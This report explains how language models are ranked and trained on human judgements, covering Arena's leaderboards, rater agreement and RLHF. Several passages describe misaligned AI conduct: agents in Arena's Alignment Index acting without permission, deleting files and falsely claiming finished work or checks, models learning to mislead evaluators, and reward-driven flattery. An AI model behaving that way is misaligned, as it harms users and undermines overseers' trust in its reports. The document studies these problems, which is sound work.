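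| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53% | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 53% | 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 | 53% | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 54% | 3 |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 | 1482 ± 5 | 34,708 | 56% | – |

Four models share first place under the confidence-interval rule, and the next six share third because only two models are clearly ahead of them. Even first and thirtieth place are only 45 points apart, which means that voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 comparisons between the two.

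Claude Opus 4.6 has the same rating as Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer and more expensive model from the same company. The 95% interval for the difference between their ratings extends about 9.5 points either side of zero, so even allowing for sampling error, voters prefer the newer model at most about 51.4% of the time.

The ranking for front-end coding, in which people judge websites and apps built by models, was very different. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1824 points, only 5 more than Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 was outside the top ten, where the lowest rating was 1743. The two tables' ratings are not on a common scale, but the win rates they imply can be compared. In front-end coding, first place was 186 points ahead of thirtieth, which implies that the top model would win 74% of the time between the two, compared with 56% in the other table.

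### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. Arena's style control estimates how much such features affect votes and subtracts the effect. As LMArena explains in its account of its ranking software, the program extends the Bradley–Terry model with features of the answers. With length as the only feature, the calculation is

log-odds that A wins = sA − sB + β × (length of A − length of B)

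The program estimates β, the effect of length, from all the votes together with the models' scores.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, which gives it a 70-point lead, and A's answers are always longer. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 57% of the time, length accounts for 49 of those points. The remaining 21 points correspond to a win rate of 53%.

Style control can remove too much or too little. If a longer answer is better because it includes a necessary warning, style control may remove part of that benefit along with the effect of length. It also cannot correct for a feature nobody has measured, such as a confident tone. Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, since good formatting and prose help people, and that the bigger danger is polish that distracts readers from an answer's errors.

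### Votes and factual errors

In July 2026 Arena began checking facts directly. Its system takes a random sample of comparisons, picks out claims that can be checked on the web, and has search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins the comparison on factuality. Arena then fits one set of ratings to both the human votes and the factuality results, with a default weight of 25% on factuality.

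If only one model makes checkable claims, the comparison is a tie when those claims are true on the whole, and that model loses when they are false. A model that refuses to answer therefore can't lose on factuality, although voters would punish it for refusing.

The first analysis covered 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons, and the system judged 87% of the claims true. Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their ratings from human votes. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT models rose or stayed level.

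The fact-checkers are AI systems and may miss the same errors that the models they check make. They also leave out opinions and anything they can't verify online. Still, the weak correlation is good evidence that votes miss many errors. It may also help explain why the November top ten for text contains no OpenAI model, while the top ten for front-end coding contains four. This can only be a partial explanation, because the factuality analysis covered earlier models.

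### Why an old model can tie with a new one

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 may be tied because everyday chat has become too easy to separate them. Suppose the newer model wins 80% of comparisons on prompts where its extra ability shows, and 50% on all others. The votes are consistent with an overall win rate of at most 51.4%, so fewer than 5% of prompts could be of the first kind. That is plausible if most people ask for recipes, emails and explanations of familiar subjects.

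In this case the vote would be accurate. Someone who wants an email written may gain nothing from a model that can also design a database, so the older model's lower price matters more to them than the difference in ability.

The tie could also arise because voters can't detect a real difference. If one answer about a tax rule is right and the other contains a plausible mistake, many people will choose by tone or layout. The results on factuality suggest that this happens fairly often. Arena also notes that obvious failures have become less common and that differences in quality have become subtler.

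The coding results suggest that voters are much better at telling models apart when they can see and try what each has made, since a broken button is easier to notice than a false sentence. The comparison isn't perfect, because Claude Fable 5.2 ran at different settings in the two rankings and people who test websites may be more expert than the average visitor.

The text ranking probably reflects both effects: many prompts give a better model no chance to do better, and on some others voters miss what it did better. Developers could safely ignore a true tie, but a tie due to unnoticed errors would call for expert markers or automatic checks. The votes alone do not show how much of the tie each effect explains.

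### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025 researchers from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and several universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticized how Arena treated different developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result can gain from luck as well as quality.

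The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that the site had stopped showing many models without announcing it. They began the study after noticing that their own open model, Aya Expanse, appeared less often than companies' closed models. The programmer Willison quotes a passage on his blog in which they described private testing as "selectively disclosed" and limited to a few providers.

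Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine that year, which by its count was two or three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested. It also rejected the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models because the figure excluded models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. With those included, open models made up 40.9%.

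The most important disagreement was over how much of an advantage private tests give. The paper had illustrated the advantage with a simulation in which picking the best variant added more than 100 points. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes arrived.

Arena's figure is about right if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good variants should land about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the average by chance. With 27 variants, the gain is about 13 points. Luck alone would produce a 100-point gain only if each variant had about 60 votes.

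But variants usually differ, since companies make them to try different things. Suppose voters' true liking for 27 variants varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. The top-scoring variant would then score about 42 points above the average. By Gao and colleagues' formula for picking the highest score, about 91% of this lead would be real. In November 2026, 42 extra points would have lifted the thirtieth-ranked model above the second.

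Arena is therefore right that luck adds little, and the paper is right that private testing can be a large advantage. It is still unclear whether "real" appeal to Arena's voters is the same as quality. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find their best models. But if voters reward flattery or neat formatting, testing also helps companies find the variant that flatters most or has the neatest formatting, and new votes from similar people will not reduce that advantage.

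The part that comes from luck also takes a while to disappear. If Arena pools all the votes equally, a bonus of 11 points from the first 3,000 votes is still 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones, about the gap between first and second place in November. It falls to 1 point after another 28,000. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The label is useful, but 2,000 votes is a bit early to treat a lead of a few points as settled.

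Arena's objections to two other results were stronger. The researchers had submitted the same model twice and received ratings of 1069 and 1054, but the confidence intervals were around 20 points or more on each side, so chance could easily explain the difference. They had also reported that training on Arena data improved performance by up to 112%, but that experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as the judge and no human votes.

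Arena's later work nevertheless supports the concern about access to data. In October 2026, Arena announced that it had trained image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rubric rewards, and that one of them, FLUX.2-dev, had risen to second place in its live text-to-image ranking. Training on the preferences of Arena's voters can evidently raise a model's rank there. Arena says that companies testing unreleased models on its platform receive some of the conversations.

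Arena accepted the complaint about removed models and said that it would mark them clearly. It now keeps a public list of them.

### The tuned version of Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is an example of what private testing can produce. The model that Meta entered on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, quickly reached second place, but it was different from the model that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

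LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, changed its policy and added the public version of Maverick to the site, where it entered at about 32nd place. An 11-point bonus from lucky selection could not explain such a large drop. Meta had apparently found a style that voters liked and then released a model without it.

The first result was an accurate measurement of a model that almost nobody could use. Developers can see from it how much tuning could raise an Arena rating. The votes don't measure whether such tuning also made the answers more useful.

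### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Out of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, they had to remove only two for GPT-4-1106-preview to overtake GPT-4-0125-preview.

GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both of the removed votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley–Terry rating, because when the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal would. The voters may have had good reasons for their choices, or they may have clicked the wrong button.

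| Comparisons | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The search looks for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so it does not show how likely the ranking is to change by chance. It mainly shows that the top two models were almost level, which their confidence intervals should also show. Similarly, few people would conclude from the basketball result that basketball games are mostly noise. However, the researchers also tested rankings based on confidence intervals and found cases where a single clear leader lost that status after a few votes were removed.

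MT-bench, the most stable of the five, uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, which Huang and colleagues suggest explains its stability. It also compares only six models, whose scores may be further apart.

### Careless and hostile votes

Random votes make models look more alike. If 10% of voters click at random, a true win rate of 56.4% becomes 55.8%, and the corresponding lead shrinks from 45 points to about 40. The order stays the same on average, but nearly level models can easily change places. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of Arena votes with random ones, two models moved by up to five places.

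Hostile votes distort the ranking more because they all shift a model's score in the same direction. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons, and someone then arranges for 10% of the votes in those comparisons to favor it regardless of the answers. Its win rate rises to 55%, which adds about 35 points to its rating. In the November table, 35 points would have moved Kimi K3 from 22nd place to second.

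To rig the ranking, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote each anonymous answer. Huang and colleagues describe work by other researchers showing that this is often possible, and that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could change the top places. A close ranking needs stricter defences than one with wide gaps, because fewer false votes can change it.

### Whose preferences the rating averages

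Arena's voters chose to visit a free website for trying out language models, so they are unlike the norm group of an IQ test. In the data from 2023 and early 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. French, German, Spanish, Russian and Japanese each accounted for less than 2%.

A model could therefore be very bad at French with little effect on its rating. If it normally wins half its comparisons but loses all of the 2% that are in French, its overall win rate falls by one percentage point and its rating by about 7 points. The French government runs its own blind comparison site, compar:IA, to collect prompts and preferences from French speakers. Such a site can show a French school or ministry which models French speakers prefer, but it has fewer voters than a worldwide one.

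Averaging can also produce a tie between two models when voters strongly prefer one or the other. Suppose 60% of voters like short answers and 40% like detailed ones. A terse model wins 70% of its comparisons against a more detailed model among the first group and 20% among the second. Its overall win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. Someone reading the ranking would conclude that the choice between the models hardly matters, even though each group would do better with a different one.

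With three or more models, preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 55% of the time. No set of ratings can reproduce these results, because a rating always puts the models in a line. If each pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by their average win rate:

| Model | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry rank | Share in the maximal lottery |
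|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.5% | 2 | 57% |
| B | 55.0% | 1 | 14% |
| C | 42.5% | 3 | 29% |

B ranks first, although most voters prefer A to B, because so many of B's wins are against C. If C's maker entered an identical copy of C, B's average would rise to 60% and A's would fall to 50%, even though voters' opinions of A and B had not changed.

The last column uses maximal lotteries, a rule from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability so that a random draw wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any single option. Here the probabilities are 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 2/7 for C. Against B, for example, A's lead of 20 percentage points and C's deficit of 40 cancel out, because 4/7 × 20 equals 2/7 × 40. A model that beats every other model head to head gets a probability of 100%.

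This rule reflects majority preferences better than an average does, and adding copies of C would only split C's share among them. But it would be an awkward guide for developers, because when a ranking has one clear winner, every other model has a probability of zero, and a new version could improve a great deal without its result changing. A developer who serves distinct groups of users would probably learn more from separate ratings for each group.

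### From votes to finished tasks

In 2026 Arena started to rank agents by how their work turns out instead of by side-by-side votes. Each session uses one agent, and the site picks the main model at random (Arena, 2026). People give the agent jobs such as writing code or analysing files. In one week the site recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were code writing.

Choosing the model at random matters because people might otherwise give the hardest tasks to the strongest models. Random assignment means that a difference in average results can be attributed to the model. If users confirm that 60% of one model's tasks succeeded, compared with 50% for the average model, the first model's effect on that signal is 10 percentage points. Arena calls the average of these effects across all its signals "net improvement".

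There have been four signals since 18 November 2026, according to Arena's help pages (Arena, 2026): how often users confirm that a task is finished, whether they praise more than they complain, whether the agent fixes a mistake when a user points it out, and how quickly it recovers from its own errors in running commands. Only the first three depend on a person's reaction.

These measurements separate models much more clearly than the text votes do. In the November ranking reported by IT之家, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.4%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.1% and Gemini 4 Neon with 18.3%. In the text ranking, Neon was 10 points ahead of Fable 5.2.

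Users can still approve bad work. Arena found that agents occasionally present an unfinished job as complete, and a user who doesn't check may approve it. People who give up in frustration may also leave without giving feedback, which would make a weak model look better than it is. The ratings also depend on which models are competing, because a strong new model raises the average against which Arena measures the others.

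To catch some of these failures, Arena introduced an Alignment Index in October 2026, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It counts how often an agent acts without permission, attributes something to users that the evidence contradicts, or claims to have finished when it has not. The highest-scoring models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Arena reported that newer generations did better, although even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

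### Who pays for the ranking

Arena publishes its rankings for free and earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that this service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of its launch. Customers pay for what they use, so that figure is not guaranteed yearly income. In October 2026, Arena announced a $200 million investment at a $3.1 billion valuation.

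Some of Arena's paying customers make the models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that payment changes any model's rank. Arena's income depends on companies caring about the ranking, so it has reason to protect the ranking's reputation and to keep its largest customers happy.

LMArena published the code that calculates its ratings, and anyone can run it on the votes LMArena releases. But LMArena releases only part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation more easily than they can check which models appeared, how often they appeared, and which votes were discarded.

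## Paid human raters, their agreement and their cost

Arena's visitors type whatever prompts they like, and nobody checks how carefully they read the answers. A company that pays raters can choose them, decide what they see, tell them what to look for and drop those who do the job badly.

### Choosing and instructing raters

OpenAI described the work of its paid raters in unusual detail for InstructGPT, a family of models it trained on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

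Candidates first took a test in which they flagged passages that could upset people, ranked answers to the same prompt and wrote their own replies to delicate requests. OpenAI wanted about 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies, but it did not apply either threshold strictly. The final choice was subjective, partly because the company wanted a team that could recognise offensive language about many groups.

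For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked contractors to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and usually to put truth and harmlessness first. In borderline cases, they had to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. When contractors were producing training data, however, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. A very useful answer with a false detail could therefore win in the training data and lose in the final evaluation, even if the rater's opinion of it had not changed. The contractors also had to guess from the prompt alone what its writer had wanted.

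Contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had problems such as invented facts or harmful advice. They then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking collects preference pairs efficiently, because n answers give n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or six from four answers and 36 from nine. But the pairs overlap, so a rater who misreads one of nine answers may get eight pairs wrong. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, its reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

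Employers also need to notice raters who stop reading. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored these below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes stricter checks for a large preference dataset. In the main phase, raters had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The organisers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks, and treated copied explanations and suspected use of AI as grounds for removal.

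### How far raters agree

The InstructGPT contractors, who had taken a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Unless the second group had easier answers to compare, the test did not make raters more consistent.

An agreement of 73% sounds high, but two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

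κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they agree on 73% of pairs, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46. Two raters would get this result if they reliably agreed on 46% of the pairs and tossed coins for the other 54%, because they would also agree on about half of those.

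Chance agreement depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers agreed with Scale AI's labellers on 46% of choices about summaries, where guessing would give 25%. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), two people checked 45 test questions, a case very close to the worked example. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models checked whether answers about disputed historical credit left out a claimant entirely, and such omissions were rare. The table includes the chance agreement implied by the last two sources' figures.

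| Judgement | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers (worked example) | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Two people checking test questions | 71.1% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Researchers and labellers judging summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Two models looking for a rare fault | 97.0% | 92.5% | 0.60 |

The 97% agreement is less impressive than it looks because an annotator who never reported the fault would have agreed with the other about 96% of the time. But kappa can understate agreement when one label is rare, since a few disagreements then lower it a lot. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, would be about 0.97 for the same data. An agreement figure therefore means little without knowing which statistic it is and how common each label was.

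If one answer in every pair is better and raters make mistakes independently, 73% agreement means each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be right about 93% of the time. Paying for three judgements instead of one is then a good way to reduce errors in the data.

Often, though, raters disagree because the question has no settled answer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes six German speakers who labelled hate speech on TikTok. Pairs of them agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% on clear ones. A majority vote on a contested topic mostly reflects which opinion was more common among the people hired.

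### Errors that raters miss

Majority votes also fail when raters tend to make the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to mark ten kinds of error in models' answers. A second group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score most, and false statements lowered it much less, so a model could improve its score considerably while still getting facts wrong.

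The researchers then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowd workers reported too few errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. The workers thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

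Assertiveness and overall score had a correlation of 0.68. That alone does not show that raters gave confident answers higher scores than they deserved, since a good answer may have reason to sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing for. The 97% result on misplaced answers shows that the raters were mostly paying attention. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was lower on factual errors (0.64), which take work to check, than on refusals (0.94), which anyone can see.

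Time limits make checking harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right, after seeing a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Even before the researchers trained the model on human approval, the evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

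Ten students who judged computer programs did better and were wrong 31% of the time, but they had ten minutes for each program and could run it. In a pilot study, such evaluators averaged only 2.4 simple tests per program. Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain these errors, because the pay rewarded accuracy. A right answer about a passage earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

### Raters who use AI themselves

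Crowd workers paid by the task earn more per hour if they let a language model do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and recorded workers' keystrokes. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold. The study covered only 46 summaries, so the 95% ranges for these two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

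A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated language model use among crowd workers at about 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to copy and paste cut that use by about half.

More recent results vary widely between platforms. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. They detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid it, but use on Prolific was already so low that the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse answers. The researchers inferred AI use mainly from pasted text and other behaviour, so they can't be certain which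 answers AI wrote.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a language model had written. Most of the 44 excluded such answers, but 13.6% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

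All these studies concern written answers. Someone who rates a model's output only has to click, which leaves no pasted text to find. The studies therefore don't show how many raters ask another model which answer is better. If many do, the preference pairs record those models' choices. Agreement would probably also rise, because raters would be consulting the same few models, and the employer might take this as a sign of careful work.

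### From crowd workers to experts

Crowd workers were a sensible choice when tasks were simple. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, researchers showed in 2008 that the combined judgements of several non-experts could match an expert's on a range of language tasks. Non-experts are much less likely to match an expert on a contract or a treatment plan, because people who don't know the relevant rule will all miss the same mistake.

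Language models now compete with crowd workers for simpler labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models' agreement with human coders closely followed the coders' agreement with each other, while crowd workers consistently agreed with the coders less. The comparison with crowd workers used a small selection of texts, but it suggests that a model could give a developer who needs routine labels nearly everything a crowd could, at lower cost.

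Experts disagree with each other as well as with crowd workers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these.

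The overall ranking of the six models was the same whichever group of raters Jha used, but most of the models were several points apart. Changing the group typically moved the gap between two models by about 2.6 percentage points. Jha calculates that in a ranking of ten models spread over the same range, at least one would change places 86% of the time. The leading models in Arena's November text ranking were much closer together than that, so a different group of voters could easily have put them in a different order.

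Individual judgements matter more than the ranking of models when a developer trains a reward model, because the reward model learns from each pair. Replacing crowd workers with experts would therefore teach it noticeably different preferences, even if both groups ranked the finished models identically.

### Professionals compare finished work

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether professionals prefer a model's work to a colleague's (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations based the tasks on their own work. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

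A grader from the same occupation as the human professional received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results, won or tied against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders liked its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The win rate alone does not show whether a model needs to improve its formatting or its accuracy.

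The grading could not always be blind, because the team removed model names from the files but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The professional graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. This measure counts half an agreement when one grader chooses a tie and the other a winner, so the figure isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%. If graders chose at random, picking each side 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time, their agreement would be 52% on this measure. Correcting for that level of chance agreement gives about 0.4, slightly below the 0.46 in the worked example. In a separate check, other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings.

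Experienced professionals evidently still disagree about which of two reports is better. They probably notice mistakes that crowd workers would miss, but GDPval did not include crowd workers for comparison.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders took 109 minutes the first time they saw a task, while professionals took 404 minutes to do one from scratch. For each model, OpenAI collected three attempts at each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, these would take one person about a year of full-time work.

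OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which is much cheaper than human graders and agreed with them 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which is a serious weakness in a tool for deciding whether those models have improved.

### Pay and the companies that supply raters

Veselovsky and colleagues paid $1 for a summary that they expected to take four minutes, and Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, both equivalent to $15 an hour. GDPval's graders would cost about $47 an hour at median wages for their occupations, so 1,980 one-hour comparisons would cost about $94,000 per model. OpenAI estimated costs from national wage data and expects its estimates to be too low because its graders were more experienced than most people in their fields.

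In an anonymous survey, the InstructGPT contractors generally said that they enjoyed the task and thought the pay fair, though some found it repetitive. Only 19 people replied, however, and the survey came from their employer. Online workers are in a weaker position if a client suspects them of using AI. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, and of the 44 who had seen AI-written answers, 38.6% had rejected workers' submissions and 15.9% had withheld payment. These researchers relied on signs such as an AI-like style or a fast completion time, which can also be found in the work of an honest person who writes fluently.

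Supplying experts has become a large business. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment company, finds lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to assess models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures The Information took from a financial document. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year. In November, Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

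About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, so it depends heavily on a few customers. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed by July. These companies also share Mercor as a supplier for some of their most sensitive material, since tasks and marking instructions reveal what a developer is trying to improve.

Mercor expects to get less than a third of its revenue from foundation-model companies by 2030, and to earn more from other businesses that want to test or adapt models. It is also preparing for developers to buy fewer human judgements. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July the company bought Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor's chief executive had backed. Deeptune builds simulated software environments in which a model can practise a task and learn from the result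 without a person rating every attempt.

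## What happens when a model is trained on human approval

During reinforcement learning, a language model writes far more answers than paid raters could judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict how raters would judge the other answers.

### The three steps of RLHF

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting preference pairs. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored its answers.

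The reward model gives each answer a score r. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it has the scores the wrong way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training also pushes the scores of the second pair almost three times as hard as those of the first, so it concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

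In a test on separate groups of contractors, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose judgments they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. Two contractors agreed with each other about as often, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

Training the language model then tries to maximise the average of

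r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The second term penalizes the current model for drifting from the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The starting model criticises the plan 90% of the time and praises it 10% of the time, but the reward model scores praise at 2 and criticism at 1. With λ at 0.5, training would settle here:

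| | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability before training | 10% | 90% |
| Probability after training | 45% | 55% |
| Penalty | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward minus penalty | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At the start there is no penalty, so praise is worth a full point more than the other answer, and training makes it more common. As praise becomes more common, the penalty on it grows until the two answers are worth the same. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't correct the reward itself. With λ at 0.1, the model would still end up praising the plan more than 99.9% of the time.

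### What RLHF achieved in InstructGPT

Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

GPT-3 had only been trained to continue text, so a much smaller model that reliably attempted the task could beat it, though the small model surely contained no more knowledge. Some of the gain came from imitating good answers, before any reward model was involved.

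Accuracy improved too. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater can find these errors by looking at the text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

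RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading and translation, which the team called an "alignment tax". Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the last step of training reversed much of the drop without making raters like the answers less.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

When Gao and colleagues optimised answers for an imperfect reward model, the proxy, the "true" reward from their stand-in for human judges rose and then fell. They fitted a curve to the true reward for each method:

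best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The coefficient α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-n, the true reward then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, with a gain of 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would gain only 0.66, even though the proxy would score those answers higher. In the reinforcement learning formula, the reduction per unit of d grows with log d, so the true reward declines more gradually. That formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

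The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve then predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models led to higher true rewards. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and gave no more true reward at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

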